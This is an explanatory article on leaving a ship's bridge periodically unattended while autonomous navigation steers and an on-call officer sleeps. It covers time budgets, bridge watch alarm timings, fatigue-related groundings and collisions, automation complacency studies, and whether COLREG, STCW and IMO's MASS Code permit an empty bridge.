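# Autonomous ships with an unattended bridge: calling a sleeping or distant crew member to take over

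## What does it mean to leave a ship's bridge unattended?

The bridge is the room where a ship's crew navigates and steers. Current rules require a qualified officer to be there whenever the ship is at sea. An unattended bridge is one that the crew leaves empty for a limited period, such as a few hours at night on the ocean, while the ship navigates itself and everyone remains on board. Many documents call it "periodically unattended" or "periodically unmanned". The officer who would have been on the bridge becomes the on-call officer, who may sleep or work elsewhere but must come to the bridge when an alert sounds.

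Ships do not yet sail with an unattended bridge in ordinary service, but shipowners, equipment makers and research institutes are working towards it. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous ships that is not yet mandatory.

### The watch on the bridge

The officer of the watch is the deck officer in charge of navigation during a given period. This officer stands in for the master (the captain), who is always responsible for the ship, even when off the bridge. *B0*, a white paper by Lehtovaara and Tervo that the engineering company ABB published in 2018, divides the officer's work into navigation, watchkeeping and radio. Navigation means repeatedly finding the ship's position, comparing it with the planned route and checking the instruments, including the compasses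 and depth sounder. Watchkeeping is mostly keeping a look-out. The international collision regulations (COLREG) require a look-out at all times, by sight and hearing as well as by radar and other means, so that the officer can judge whether another vessel is coming too close and turn or slow down. On the radio, the officer listens for distress calls and other ships, and decides which messages matter. Engine-room alarms also sound on the bridge.

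An officer in any doubt about what to do must also tell the master "without any hesitation", according to *Watchkeeping standards*, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's text of the international requirements. An automatic system calls for help only under the conditions its designers specified, so it may not call about a problem they didn't foresee, even one that would make an officer doubtful.

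The officer may be alone on the bridge by day in good conditions. A look-out joins the officer at night, and a helmsman joins them in special conditions. ABB calls these bridges B1, B2 and B3, after the number of people on them, so a bridge with nobody on it is B0.

On a deep-sea cargo ship, three officers usually take turns keeping watch, four hours on and eight off. At 3 a.m. the second officer typically has the watch, while the master and the other two deck officers sleep in their cabins. The engineers are asleep too on the many ships whose engine rooms run unattended at night, with an alarm to call the engineer on duty. Small coastal ships may have only two navigators, often the master and a mate, who relieve each other every six hours and never get a full night's sleep. Because officers alone at night have dozed off and run their ships aground, ships carry a bridge watch alarm (BNWAS),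 which checks that the officer of the watch is responding and calls others if not.

### One imagined night

An imaginary bulk carrier is in the middle of the North Atlantic at night, making 15 knots (nautical miles per hour) in clear weather. This example uses the limits Lehtovaara and Tervo proposed.

At 10 p.m. the officer works through a checklist. The radar and the voyage plan show no vessel, land or shallow water within 96 nautical miles ahead, up to 45 degrees either side of the track, and nothing within 10 miles in any direction. Visibility is good, the sea is low and there is no ice. The navigation equipment and its backups work, the engine room is fit to run unattended, and the alarm rings in the officer's cabin. The officer records all this in the logbook. A ship's operational envelope is the written description of the conditions in which its people and machines together can operate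 it safely. The bridge can be left empty in only some of those conditions.

The officer then hands over to the autonomous navigation system and goes to bed. Under specified conditions, the system steers, keeps look-out by sensors and avoids collisions without human action. Even if nothing happens during the night, the bridge can be left unattended only for a limited time. Lehtovaara and Tervo calculate this limit by dividing the radar's maximum range by the ship's speed and subtracting one hour for the officer to respond. With a range of 96 nautical miles and a speed of 15 knots, the limit is 96 / 15 − 1 = 5.4 hours, so somebody must check the bridge by 3:24 a.m. At 10 knots, the limit is 8 hours and 36 minutes.

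At 1 a.m. the radar picks up a slow vessel 20 miles ahead, moving in the same direction at 5 knots. The sector ahead is no longer clear, so the alarm rings and wakes the officer, who dresses and reaches the bridge at 1:12. If the officer hadn't answered, the alarm would have gone on to the master and the chief engineer. The mustering time, from the alarm to the officer's arrival on the bridge, is 12 minutes. Lehtovaara and Tervo allow at most 15.

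After reaching the bridge, the officer needs time before taking charge. Their eyes have to adjust to the dark, and they need situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. Lehtovaara and Tervo allow up to 45 minutes for this. By 1:45 our officer has situational awareness, takes control and alters course. The takeover time, from the alert until the person is on the bridge and ready to decide, is 45 minutes. The time budget, from the alert until the last moment when a person can still prevent harm, is a little under two hours, because the ships are closing at 10 knots.

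If the other vessel is coming the opposite way at 15 knots, the same 20 miles last only 40 minutes, less than the hour that ABB allows for a response. The radar set has a maximum range of 96 miles, but the curve of the earth hides most ships from another ship's radar beyond some 20 or 25 miles, so it is hard to detect the vessel much earlier. The 5.4-hour limit counts only the ship's own speed, though Lehtovaara and Tervo point out that two ships at 15 knots close 96 miles in 3 hours and 12 minutes, half the time that one ship needs alone.

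So the ship must detect danger from further away, the person must respond faster, or the ship must do something sensible by itself in the meantime. If it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, such as slowing down or holding position. Older documents call this a "minimum risk condition". Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, prefer "fallback" because such a state only has to be tolerable, and is generally not the least risky one imaginable. They also suggest a much shorter response time than ABB does, 20 minutes for a sleeping crew with nobody ashore as backup, though neither figure is based on measurements of how long people take to respond.

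### Assistance, an empty bridge and an empty ship

Much of the artificial intelligence now on sale for ships supports a bridge team that stays on the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* (June 2026) calls this "assisted navigation" and puts most recent ventures in that category. If such software misses a fishing boat, the officer on watch may still see it, but on an unattended bridge nobody is there to see it until a crew member arrives.

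Rødseth and Wennersberg use an ordinary autopilot to explain the difference between automatic and autonomous. In open water, when the officer knows that no collision is possible for long enough ahead, they call the autopilot autonomous because nobody needs to watch it. Among obstacles they call it automatic, because an officer has to keep judging whether its course is still safe. Connecting it to an anti-collision radar that gives the alert early enough makes it autonomous again. The autopilot steers the same way in all three cases, so the distinction depends on whether a person may stop paying attention. Rødseth and Wennersberg hold that either the person or the automation is in control at a given time, never both.

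A bridge can also be unattended because nobody is on board. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (July 2026), describes uncrewed vessels that navigate themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support. Those navigators work in a remote operations centre, from which some or all of the ship's functions can be operated. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator there could probably take over in less than a minute, because the operator would not have to come from a cabin. Øie (2020), in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, lists drawbacks of operating a ship from a distance, including a weaker feel for its motion, dependence on the communication link and the lack of anyone on board to make repairs. A crew asleep on board is slower to respond but can look out of the window and go down to a broken pump.

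### The A3-B1 category

In May 2018, IMO was working out which of its rules could apply to ships with varying degrees of autonomy (IMO, 2018). Australia, Denmark, Finland, France and Turkey proposed a classification with two labels. The A number gives the level of autonomy, and the B number shows whether qualified operators are on board (B1) or not (B0). ABB's unrelated term "B0" means a ship with its crew on board but nobody on the bridge. An A3-B1 ship acts without needing permission and informs the qualified crew on board only in an emergency or when its systems are outside set limits.

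*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020), prepared by the classification society DNV GL for the European Maritime Safety Agency, gives the fullest reading of that definition. On an A2 ship, the level below A3, the system always informs the operator of its decisions, and the operator can override it at any stage. On an A3 ship, the system does not notify the crew while all is normal, and the crew is not expected to follow the traffic or the state of the equipment. Øie and colleagues also infer that the crew has no means of overriding the system while it is within its limits, and that trying to would be a violation. They later recommend that an officer who distrusts the system should be able to order the ship into a fallback state. That recommendation seems right, and it makes the definition considerably less strict.

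Øie and colleagues explicitly assume that the system can recognise when a situation is outside its limits, and leaving the bridge unattended depends on this assumption. If designers set the limits wrongly or left one out, the alert comes late or does not come, and an officer asleep below has no other way of knowing they are needed.

Three hypothetical ships illustrate the category. A 130-metre container feeder runs about 300 miles between Bremerhaven and Kristiansand. Its crew of four, two for the bridge and deck and two for the engine, works 12-hour shifts without a cook. Someone mans the bridge for one hour in every 42, or 2% of the time. An ocean-going bulk carrier with the same crew needs someone there for two hours in 290, about 1%. A car ferry on a Norwegian fjord crossing still needs an officer on the bridge for 50 minutes of every hour, because of shallows and pleasure boats. The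 cargo ships' percentages slightly understate how much of the voyage needs a manned bridge, since they include time in port. The feeder is under way for 18 of its 42 hours, so its bridge is manned for nearly 6% of the time at sea.

The feeder also crosses the traffic off the Elbe and the main route into the Baltic. Under ABB's conditions, its bridge could hardly ever be empty there. Øie and colleagues assume instead that the system handles most dense traffic alone, though one of their examples of supervision is having someone on or near the bridge in such areas, which would raise the 2%. ABB's ship calls the officer as soon as another vessel appears ahead, so the software has little to handle, but the officer may be woken repeatedly at night. The A3-B1 ship deals with other vessels itself and calls when it cannot cope, so its officer gets fewer calls but has to take over in harder situations.

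### Why leave the bridge at all?

The first reason researchers give for leaving the bridge unattended is fatigue. *Alert*, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) page on its unattended-bridge project, attributes many accidents and near-accidents to irregular sleep, monotonous work, and long hours in port and in busy waters. Two earlier projects, Horizon (2012) and Martha (2013–2016), rearranged the watch schedule without reducing the total hours on watch, and conditions on board did not improve significantly. MARIN therefore wants to reduce the hours on watch, following the example of the unattended engine room, which lets engineers do their maintenance by day and sleep at night.

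Lehtovaara and Tervo also point to boredom. An officer crossing an ocean in fine weather can spend a whole watch looking at radar screens and an empty sea without touching anything, and may then react late when something does happen. They believe the bridge team will be more alert when responding to an alarm than when a danger builds up slowly. They offer no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the 45 minutes they allow the same officer to get used to the dark and assess the situation.

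MARIN also reports that well-trained seafarers leave the profession partly because of these working conditions. In 2018, Lehtovaara and Tervo cited the shipowners' association BIMCO on the shrinking supply of competent seafarers. BIMCO is still concerned, and has extended its position on seafarers from fair treatment to the long-term sustainability of the whole workforce (BIMCO, 2026).

The remaining motive is cost, which conflicts with the others. An owner can use the saved watch hours to let the same crew sleep, or to sail with fewer people. Cutting an officer saves money but leaves one fewer person to call to the bridge. Øie and colleagues point out that in a crew of four, the officer on duty may miss the alarm while the only other navigator is asleep or sick. A smaller crew also leaves more work for each person, and they warn that a busy officer may put off going to the bridge.

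The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers' unions, argued in *Comments and proposals for interim guidelines for MASS trials* (ITF, 2019) that autonomous systems should not be used to justify smaller crews while they are still on trial and lack performance standards. After several fatal collisions and groundings, the British regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA, 2025), wrote that navigation is effective only when the watchkeeper is on the bridge, well rested and able to concentrate. Advocates of the unattended bridge would reply that a small crew cannot keep a well-rested watchkeeper there at 3 a.m.

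*Seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* reports widespread scepticism among the more than 8,000 bridge officers who answered a Norwegian survey in 2023. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), one seafarer did not want to meet an autonomous ship that ignores the bad-weather route when waves are above four metres. These answers concern autonomous ships in general, and under ABB's conditions an officer would be back on the bridge well before the waves were that high. The doubts still matter because officers would have to trust the system enough to sleep while the bridge is unattended.

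### From B0 to ALERT

ABB's 2018 concept was a proposal that Lehtovaara and Tervo expected to require changes in the law. Besides the limits on traffic and weather, they asked for cameras and microphones to replace the officer's eyes and ears, recorded radio messages that the officer must acknowledge, and at least two independent means of making every measurement. Independence is the hardest of these to achieve, because a single event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can disable several supposedly independent units at once. This is called a common-cause failure.

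The white paper aimed for technology "equivalent" to a human look-out, but Tervo has since moved away from that aim. In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), he argues that people and automation differ so much that it is meaningless to ask for equivalent performance function by function. Human look-outs do things that no procedure lists. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant who worked with Tervo on a Finnish-led research project, gives the example of a look-out who notices that the officer is overloaded and steps in. Tervo's current proposal is narrower than equivalence and easier to defend. He would use the electronic look-out in good weather on the open sea, where little changes, and leave the bridge empty only there.

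MARIN's ALERT project starts from a similar idea. Its call for partners, *Join the Alert project* (2024), described a "virtual dome" around the ship, with a larger dome meaning stricter conditions and an earlier warning. The project began with a meeting in Marseille on 9 April 2026 and will run for three years. Its partners include ABB, Lloyd's Register, the dredging company Boskalis and the container-ship owner Seaspan. Working with volunteer seafarers, they plan to list what officers actually do on watch, define safe conditions for each kind of ship and sea area, simulate routes to estimate how many watch hours these conditions would save, and test the alerts and displays in simulators. They also hope to get approval for a trial at sea and to draft an amendment to the international watchkeeping rules. According to SWZ|Maritime (2026), work has started on the first two packages, which include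 the analysis of bridge tasks. As of 2 December 2026, MARIN's project page listed no results.

Other projects include the German B ZERO and a Korean-led study announced in June 2026. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the Korean-led group will design an unattended bridge for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier of Polaris Shipping. The company is to supply crew response times from real operations, and these measurements would replace the assumed 20 minutes or one hour.

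Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues (2026) report a first experiment in *Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges*. Eight experienced navigators completed four scenarios in a bridge simulator, with the bridge either continuously manned or periodically empty. Performance, workload and situational awareness were broadly similar in both conditions, though the navigators may have foreseen events slightly better when the bridge was periodically empty. With only eight participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction. In interviews, the navigators worried about trusting the automation, failures going undetected, and having to re-engage quickly after an alarm.

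## How reliable is the human watch that would be replaced?

An unattended bridge would replace an officer who is always there, so its safety has to be judged against how well that officer keeps watch in practice. Investigators mostly see the watches that go wrong. In three cases from 2024 and 2025, an officer alone on the bridge fell asleep or stopped keeping a lookout, and each time the bridge watch alarm was off.

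### Three failed watches

The container ship NCL Salten ran aground a few metres from a house near Trondheim shortly before 6 a.m. on 22 May 2025, injuring none of the 16 people on board (Associated Press, 2025). The second officer told the police that he had fallen asleep alone on watch, and they charged him with negligent navigation (Trøndelag Police District, *Politiet har siktet en person etter at lasteskip gikk på grunn*, 2025). The police were still examining whether the manning of the bridge met the rules. According to a post in the forum thread *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, the look-out had gone off watch at 4:20 a.m., soon after sunrise. Inspectors later confirmed that the watch alarm had been off before the grounding (The Maritime Executive, *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*, 2025).

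On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber on England's east coast with a cargo of jet fuel. The fuel caught fire and one of Solong's seamen, Mark Pernia, died. According to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025), published a month later by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, Solong's master had taken over at 7 a.m. as the lone watchkeeper, neither ship had a dedicated look-out on the bridge, and visibility varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles. Solong was making about 16 knots when it hit the tanker at 9:47 a.m.

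After a jury convicted Solong's master of gross negligence manslaughter, Mr Justice Baker had to decide what had happened on the bridge in order to sentence him. In *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026), Baker thought it more likely than not that the master had kept no proper look-out from about 9 a.m., ten minutes before Solong's radar first picked up the tanker. Nobody has found that he was asleep. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of the watch, and apparently none of the three was looking ahead during that time. The master said he had followed the tanker from eight miles away, had planned to turn at one mile, and then could not engage manual steering. Baker did not believe him, partly because the master did almost nothing for a full minute after the impact. Some of the tanker's crew had wondered at the time whether Solong's bridge was empty.

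Baker found in his sentencing remarks that the master routinely sailed without the watch alarm, knowingly breaching SOLAS, the international safety convention. Baker made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision.

*MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025), a report by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes how a cargo ship nearly ran aground on 13 October 2024. The ship had only two navigators, the master and the chief officer. The chief officer took the watch at midnight. At about 5:40 a.m., in a busy shipping lane between Sweden and Denmark, he sent the look-out away on a routine safety round. He was sitting in a chair and soon fell asleep, and the ship carried straight on when it was due to turn at about 5:50.

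Swedish traffic controllers noticed the missed turn, couldn't reach the ship, and at 6:15 alerted their Danish colleagues. The Danes called the ship by voice radio, sent digital radio alerts and contacted the shipping company, which rang the ship's telephone. None of it woke the officer. At about 6:50 the master came up for his own watch and found the telephone ringing, the radio alarms sounding and the ship a mile and a half off course, heading for the Danish shore. He turned the ship away. The watch alarm was off, and neither man could remember whether anyone had switched it on.

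### How the bridge watch alarm works

The alarm's timings come from resolution MSC.128(75), IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). They are still current, since a draft test standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), incorporates them.

The alarm begins with a silent interval, which the master can set between 3 and 12 minutes. The officer can restart the interval at any time with a single action, usually pressing a button. If the interval runs out, a light flashes on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds there, with a tone meant to alert the officer without startling them. If the officer still hasn't responded 15 seconds later, a remote alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is, loud enough to wake a sleeper. After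 90 more seconds, the last stage calls other crew members who could take action. On larger ships, the installer may extend those 90 seconds to 3 minutes to give the master time to reach the bridge. Cargo ships may also sound the remote alarm in all these places at once and leave out the last stage.

| What happens if nobody responds | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting |
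|---|---|---|
| Light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| Alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| Alarm calls the master or backup officer | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Alarm calls further crew | 5 min | 14 min (15 min 30 s on larger ships) |

So the alarm may take up to 12 minutes and 30 seconds after its last reset to call another person. In that time a ship making 16 knots, as both NCL Salten and Solong were, covers 3.3 nautical miles, and the master still has to get out of bed and up to the bridge. If the officer dozes off partway through the interval, less time passes between falling asleep and the call.

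On Kairit, the alarm would very probably have been quick enough. If the chief officer was asleep by 5:45, it would have called the master before 5:58 even on its slowest setting, a few minutes after the missed turn and nearly an hour before he appeared. NCL Salten is harder to judge. The Maritime Executive reports that a spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said the accident might never have happened with the alarm on. That depends on the setting and on when the officer fell asleep, because in a fjord the shore can be closer than 3.3 miles.

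The alarm also has an optional emergency button that an officer who is awake can press to call the others at once, but on an unattended bridge nobody is there to press it.

### What the alarm cannot detect

The alarm detects only that somebody did something, although according to the IMO standard it "monitors the awareness" of the officer. An officer can press the button without looking out of the window, and ordinary use of other bridge equipment can also count as a reset. The standard does prevent the crudest tricks, because the button has to be in a place with a proper view and holding it down doesn't extend the silent interval. But if Baker is right, Solong's master went about 47 minutes without a proper look-out, and at the longest setting he could have kept the alarm quiet all that time with three presses.

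Awake and qualified people also fail to act on the information available to them. MAIB's *Collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* (2026) found that trained, experienced mariners on the tanker did not act as the collision regulations required, a failure that a watch alarm would not have detected.

A simpler weakness is that people leave the alarm off. Under the standard, only the master should be able to change its mode, which protects against a drowsy junior officer but not against a master who dislikes the alarm. The standard includes an automatic mode that starts the alarm together with the autopilot, but Lloyd's Register told shipowners that interim IMO guidance advised against using it. A ship that relies on this mode doesn't comply with SOLAS, which requires the alarm to run whenever the ship is under way at sea, including when somebody steers by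 hand. A person therefore has to switch it on. A commentator in the news article *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash* suggested that the alarm should start by itself when a ship leaves port, which would be a cheap improvement.

The problem predates these three cases. MAIB's *BBC Marmara report and safety flyer published* (2023) announced a leaflet on the common themes in accidents where crews had circumvented navigational safeguards. Some small vessels had no alarm at all. When the Nora Victoria ran aground in 2014 after its skipper fell asleep, Norway did not require an alarm on cargo ships under 150 gross tonnage. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) recommended requiring an alarm or similar barrier.

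Advocates of the unattended bridge can fairly say that the human watch is less reliable in practice than on paper. But the three ships also lacked precautions that are already available, and a look-out who stayed on the bridge or a watch alarm that was switched on might have saved them. The unattended bridge needs an alarm too, and the same owners and masters would be responsible for it. A master who leaves the watch alarm off may also neglect the alarm that calls the on-call officer. A ship can sail just as well with its watch alarm off, but designers could prevent the autonomous navigation system from taking over until somebody has tested the alarm in the officer's cabin.

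### Tired officers

Kairit's chief officer had broken no rest rule, according to his records. He had been up since about 7 a.m. the day before and had worked in port until the ship sailed at 10 p.m. He then had about two hours to rest before a seven-hour watch. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit thought he probably had not slept for the whole two hours, and doubted that two hours of sleep would have been enough. It counted his work schedule in port and the size of the crew as contributing factors. The ship had eight cabins and eight people, so the company could not have added a third navigator. The company also had no reliable way to find out whether its crews slept during their recorded hours of rest, and no rule required it to have one.

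The HORIZON project measured how such schedules affect officers. In one of its experiments, which Van Leeuwen and colleagues published in *Chronobiology International* in 2013, thirty bridge officers worked four hours on and eight off during a simulated week-long voyage in the North Sea and the English Channel. Recordings of brain activity during some of the watches showed that about a third of the officers fell asleep on at least one of them, most often on the watch from midnight to 4 a.m. The researchers also cancelled one rest period, as a busy port call might, so that officers worked 16 hours in a row. Average sleepiness rose from 4.2 to 6.5 on a nine-point scale, and reactions became slower. Officers may doze more readily in a simulator than at sea because they are in no real danger. But four on and eight off is the less demanding of the two common schedules, and Kairit's officers worked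 a harder one.

The later MARTHA project used diaries and wrist-worn activity monitors to follow crews on real voyages. It also found that night watchkeepers are the most likely to fall asleep.

The most recent evidence comes from a fatal accident in 2022, when the ferry Commodore Goodwill collided with the fishing boat L'Ecume II near Jersey, killing three fishermen. In *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*, Davies (2026) reports that the Bahamas Maritime Authority blamed shift patterns that left the ferry's crew short of sleep and a "normalised" habit of not making look-outs part of the bridge team. The fivefold figure in the headline must be an estimate, since nobody was measuring the crew's attention at the time, but it agrees with the simulator results.

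This evidence supports MARIN's argument that officers need fewer hours on watch more strongly than it supports an empty bridge. NCL Salten was in a fjord, Kairit in a shipping lane and Solong near an anchorage, and ABB's conditions would not allow an empty bridge in any of these places. When an officer falls asleep in mid-ocean, the ship usually doesn't hit anything. An unattended bridge could therefore prevent such accidents only indirectly, by letting officers sleep on the open sea and reach the coast rested. An ocean-going bulk carrier might benefit a good deal from this. Kairit's two navigators needed sleep more than most, but their ship traded between ports in the Baltic and the North Sea and would have had very few hours with the bridge empty.

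### Watching a machine that works

Fatigue isn't the only reason watchkeepers miss things. Solong's master was on a morning watch in waters he knew, and the most likely explanation is that he wasn't paying attention. Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing echoes on their screens. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report its rare double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour of a two-hour session.

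Automation makes the task harder, because there is even less to notice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants flew a simple simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and had to step in when it missed a fault. When the system's reliability varied, they caught about 80% of the faults it missed. When its reliability stayed constant, they caught only about a third, apparently because they had stopped checking. In a further experiment, participants who only had to monitor missed very little. This suggests that they missed faults largely because they had other things to do, and an officer on watch has plenty, including paperwork, radio messages and visitors from the engine room.

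These were laboratory tasks, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to ships. But the direction of the effect is well established, and it is a problem for software that assists an officer on the bridge. As the software improves, the officer needs to correct it less often and is less likely to be looking when it fails. Someone who has to watch a screen ashore for hours would have the same problem. An unattended bridge avoids it because nobody has to monitor the system. The on-call officer either sleeps or takes charge, which is more realistic to expect of a person than six hours of watching a system that nearly always works. The drawback is that a crew asleep below would catch none of the system's misses, whereas even the inattentive participants in the 1993 experiment caught a third.

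According to Out-Law News, a legal news service, MAIB concluded from its own cases that recent collisions show a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age". MAIB also noted that collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of reducing. This evidence could justify giving officers more to do on watch, or keeping a second person on the bridge, rather than leaving it unattended.

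### Accidents that did not happen

Accident reports rarely cover the watches on which an officer turned in time. The report on Kairit is a partial exception. The ship had already missed a turn when it first entered the shipping lane at about 5 a.m. The Swedish controllers called, and the chief officer answered, sounding tired, and altered course. If he had stayed awake after that, there would have been no report, and nobody outside the ship and the control room would have known about the correction. At the end of the same watch, the master saw that the telephone was ringing, the officer was asleep and the coast was ahead, and he corrected the ship's course without any procedure for that combination.

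Another such event became public only because Solong's master tried at trial to blame his failure to turn on a technical problem. A sister ship, the Samskip Express, had once had the same problem, and a simple fix had resolved it.

Saves like these hardly ever enter the statistics, which can make a replacement look better than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers on some route have to act in 10,000 situations a year and mishandle two. The statistics then show two accidents, both due to human error. An automatic system that never sleeps or gets bored would prevent both, but if it mishandled five other situations that an officer would have dealt with, accidents would rise from two to five. A count of accidents caused by officers can't show this risk because it leaves out the 9,998 situations they handled well.

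Accident counts also leave out the officers who fell asleep and woke up before anything happened. If a third of HORIZON's officers slept on watch within a week, such lapses must be far more common than groundings. The record therefore understates both how often the human watch lapses and how often it prevents harm, and nobody knows which error is larger. The ALERT partners' plan to list what officers do on watch is a start, but a list of tasks will not show how often an officer's presence prevented harm. To find that out, researchers would have to observe ordinary watches and count the times an officer noticed something the instruments had missed.

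## Do the rules allow an empty bridge?

Current rules require an officer to be on the bridge. A master who sent every officer to bed on an ordinary ocean passage would break the international watchkeeping rules, and probably the collision regulations too. The MASS Code gives governments a way to assess and certify a ship that navigates itself, but it leaves those rules in force. An on-call officer might satisfy the Code itself, depending on how a government reads a few words in it, such as "always", "ample" and "immediately".

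### Four rules that assume a person

In 2020, Øie and colleagues checked their three A3-B1 ships against the main international conventions. They found four rules that would prevent such ships from operating, because all four assume that a person monitors the ship continuously.

Two of the relevant rules are in the collision regulations. Rule 5 requires all ships to keep a constant look-out "by sight and hearing", and the regulations offer no exemption or equivalent arrangement. Under Rule 2, on responsibility, a ship that follows the other rules is still at fault if it neglects a precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen", and in special circumstances it may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Øie and colleagues call this "navigator's common sense", which includes predicting how a situation will develop, judging the risks and planning several steps ahead.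 They doubt that a ship can comply when its officer is away from the bridge and takes only a partial role in decisions.

The third rule is regulation VIII/2 of STCW, the convention on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers. Under this regulation, officers in charge of the navigational watch must be "physically present" on the bridge or in a "directly associated location" such as the chartroom. The detailed code attached to the convention more explicitly forbids the officer to leave the bridge in any circumstances until properly relieved, and the crew must never leave the bridge unattended.

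The same regulation has a different rule for engineers. An engineer officer must be "immediately available and on call", and has to be in the engine room only when required. SOLAS also sets requirements for unattended engine rooms. An amendment for navigators could use this wording, though a ship whose engine stops in mid-ocean can usually wait longer for help than a ship on a collision course.

The fourth rule, SOLAS regulation V/14, is the weakest obstacle. It requires ships to be sufficiently and efficiently manned, but doesn't require anyone to stand on the bridge. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, approves the number of crew and their qualifications. Øie and colleagues list regulation 14 among the four obstacles, which is inconsistent with their earlier conclusion that an A3-B1 ship would comply with chapter V of SOLAS. The practical difficulty is that flag states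 approve crews using guidelines meant for conventional ships.

The STCW rule is the strongest of the four. It governs where the officer has to be, so better sensors can't satisfy it.

### Can sensors keep a look-out?

Rule 5 is more open to argument. Drawing on a 2019 article by the legal scholar Henrik Ringbom, Øie and colleagues suggest that electronic equipment could satisfy the requirement of "sight and hearing". As a precedent, they cite what happened when shipbuilders began to enclose bridges and officers inside had trouble hearing other ships' sound signals. IMO amended SOLAS to accept outside microphones that relay the sound to the bridge, rather than insisting on open windows. They argue that if IMO accepted electronic hearing, it could also accept electronic sight, provided the equipment is at least as effective and safe as a diligent human look-out.

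The precedent is weaker than it looks because IMO accepted a substitute only for the officer's unaided ear. An officer on an enclosed bridge still hears the sound and decides what it means, whereas an unattended bridge needs a substitute for the officer. Rule 5 also requires the look-out to allow a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision, which takes judgement as well as detection. Supporters can reply that the autonomous navigation system makes this appraisal too, but they then have to show that it does so as well as a diligent person, and Tervo no longer aims for that equivalence.

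Øie and colleagues call the flexible reading possible but still list Rule 5 as an obstacle. Even if IMO adopted that reading, Rule 2 would still require good seamanship and STCW would require an officer on the bridge.

### What the MASS Code changes

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is resolution MSC.595(111) of its Maritime Safety Committee. The resolution invites governments to give effect to the Code from 1 July 2026. Because the Code is voluntary, its provisions use "should" where a binding convention would use "shall". It covers cargo ships, so it does not apply to the car ferry that Øie and colleagues studied.

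According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the Code applies to individual autonomous functions even when a crew on board performs the others. It would therefore cover a bulk carrier that navigates itself at night while its officers sleep.

The Code supplements the older rules without replacing them. IMO intends it for ships whose flag state considers compliance with the other rules impracticable or insufficient, but still expects those ships to comply with COLREG and the SOLAS navigation requirements. When a ship uses the Code to meet a SOLAS requirement, the flag state should record the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificate. The provisions on certificates contain nothing similar for COLREG or STCW. A ship could therefore hold a valid certificate under the Code while its master broke the STCW rule by leaving the bridge empty.

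### An officer asleep four minutes away

Suppose a ship applies the Code and its on-call officer can wake, dress and reach the bridge in four minutes, which is fast compared with the limit of up to 15 minutes that Lehtovaara and Tervo allow. At 15 knots, the ship travels one nautical mile in those four minutes.

The provisions on the master are the easiest to meet. Under paragraph 14.2.1, the master should be on board whenever any crew are, and a master asleep in a cabin is on board. Under paragraph 13.3, the master should also receive alerts and have access to the alert system "at all times". An alarm and a screen in the master's cabin would provide both. But IMO makes no exception for alerts that the on-call officer is already handling. If the provision is read literally, every alert would wake the master, which would defeat one purpose of an unattended bridge. A better design would send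 every alert to the master's screen and sound an alarm only when nobody else answered or the alert was serious. The flag state would have to decide whether a master who sleeps through a silent alert has received it.

Paragraph 8.7.4 calls for "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control, but gives no number of minutes. The relevant figure is therefore the whole takeover time, of which the four-minute mustering time is only the first part. If the officer then needed the full 45 minutes that Lehtovaara and Tervo allow on the bridge, the ship would have to call 49 minutes ahead, or about 12 miles at 15 knots. Similarly, under paragraph 10.7, the software should let people take over within a time that minimises risk and disruption. A sleeping officer can meet both provisions if the ship calls early enough, but if it can't,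 a shorter walk to the bridge won't help much.

The override provision, 16.5, is ambiguous. Under it, people should be able to override the autonomous navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and "allow for control to be taken immediately". On one reading, somebody must be able to take control at any moment, so an officer four minutes away would not satisfy the provision. On the other, the override must work as soon as a person uses it, without a long sequence of menus or waiting for the software to accept the command. The second reading fits the text better because the sentence describes equipment, and it would allow an officer to take control after reaching the bridge.

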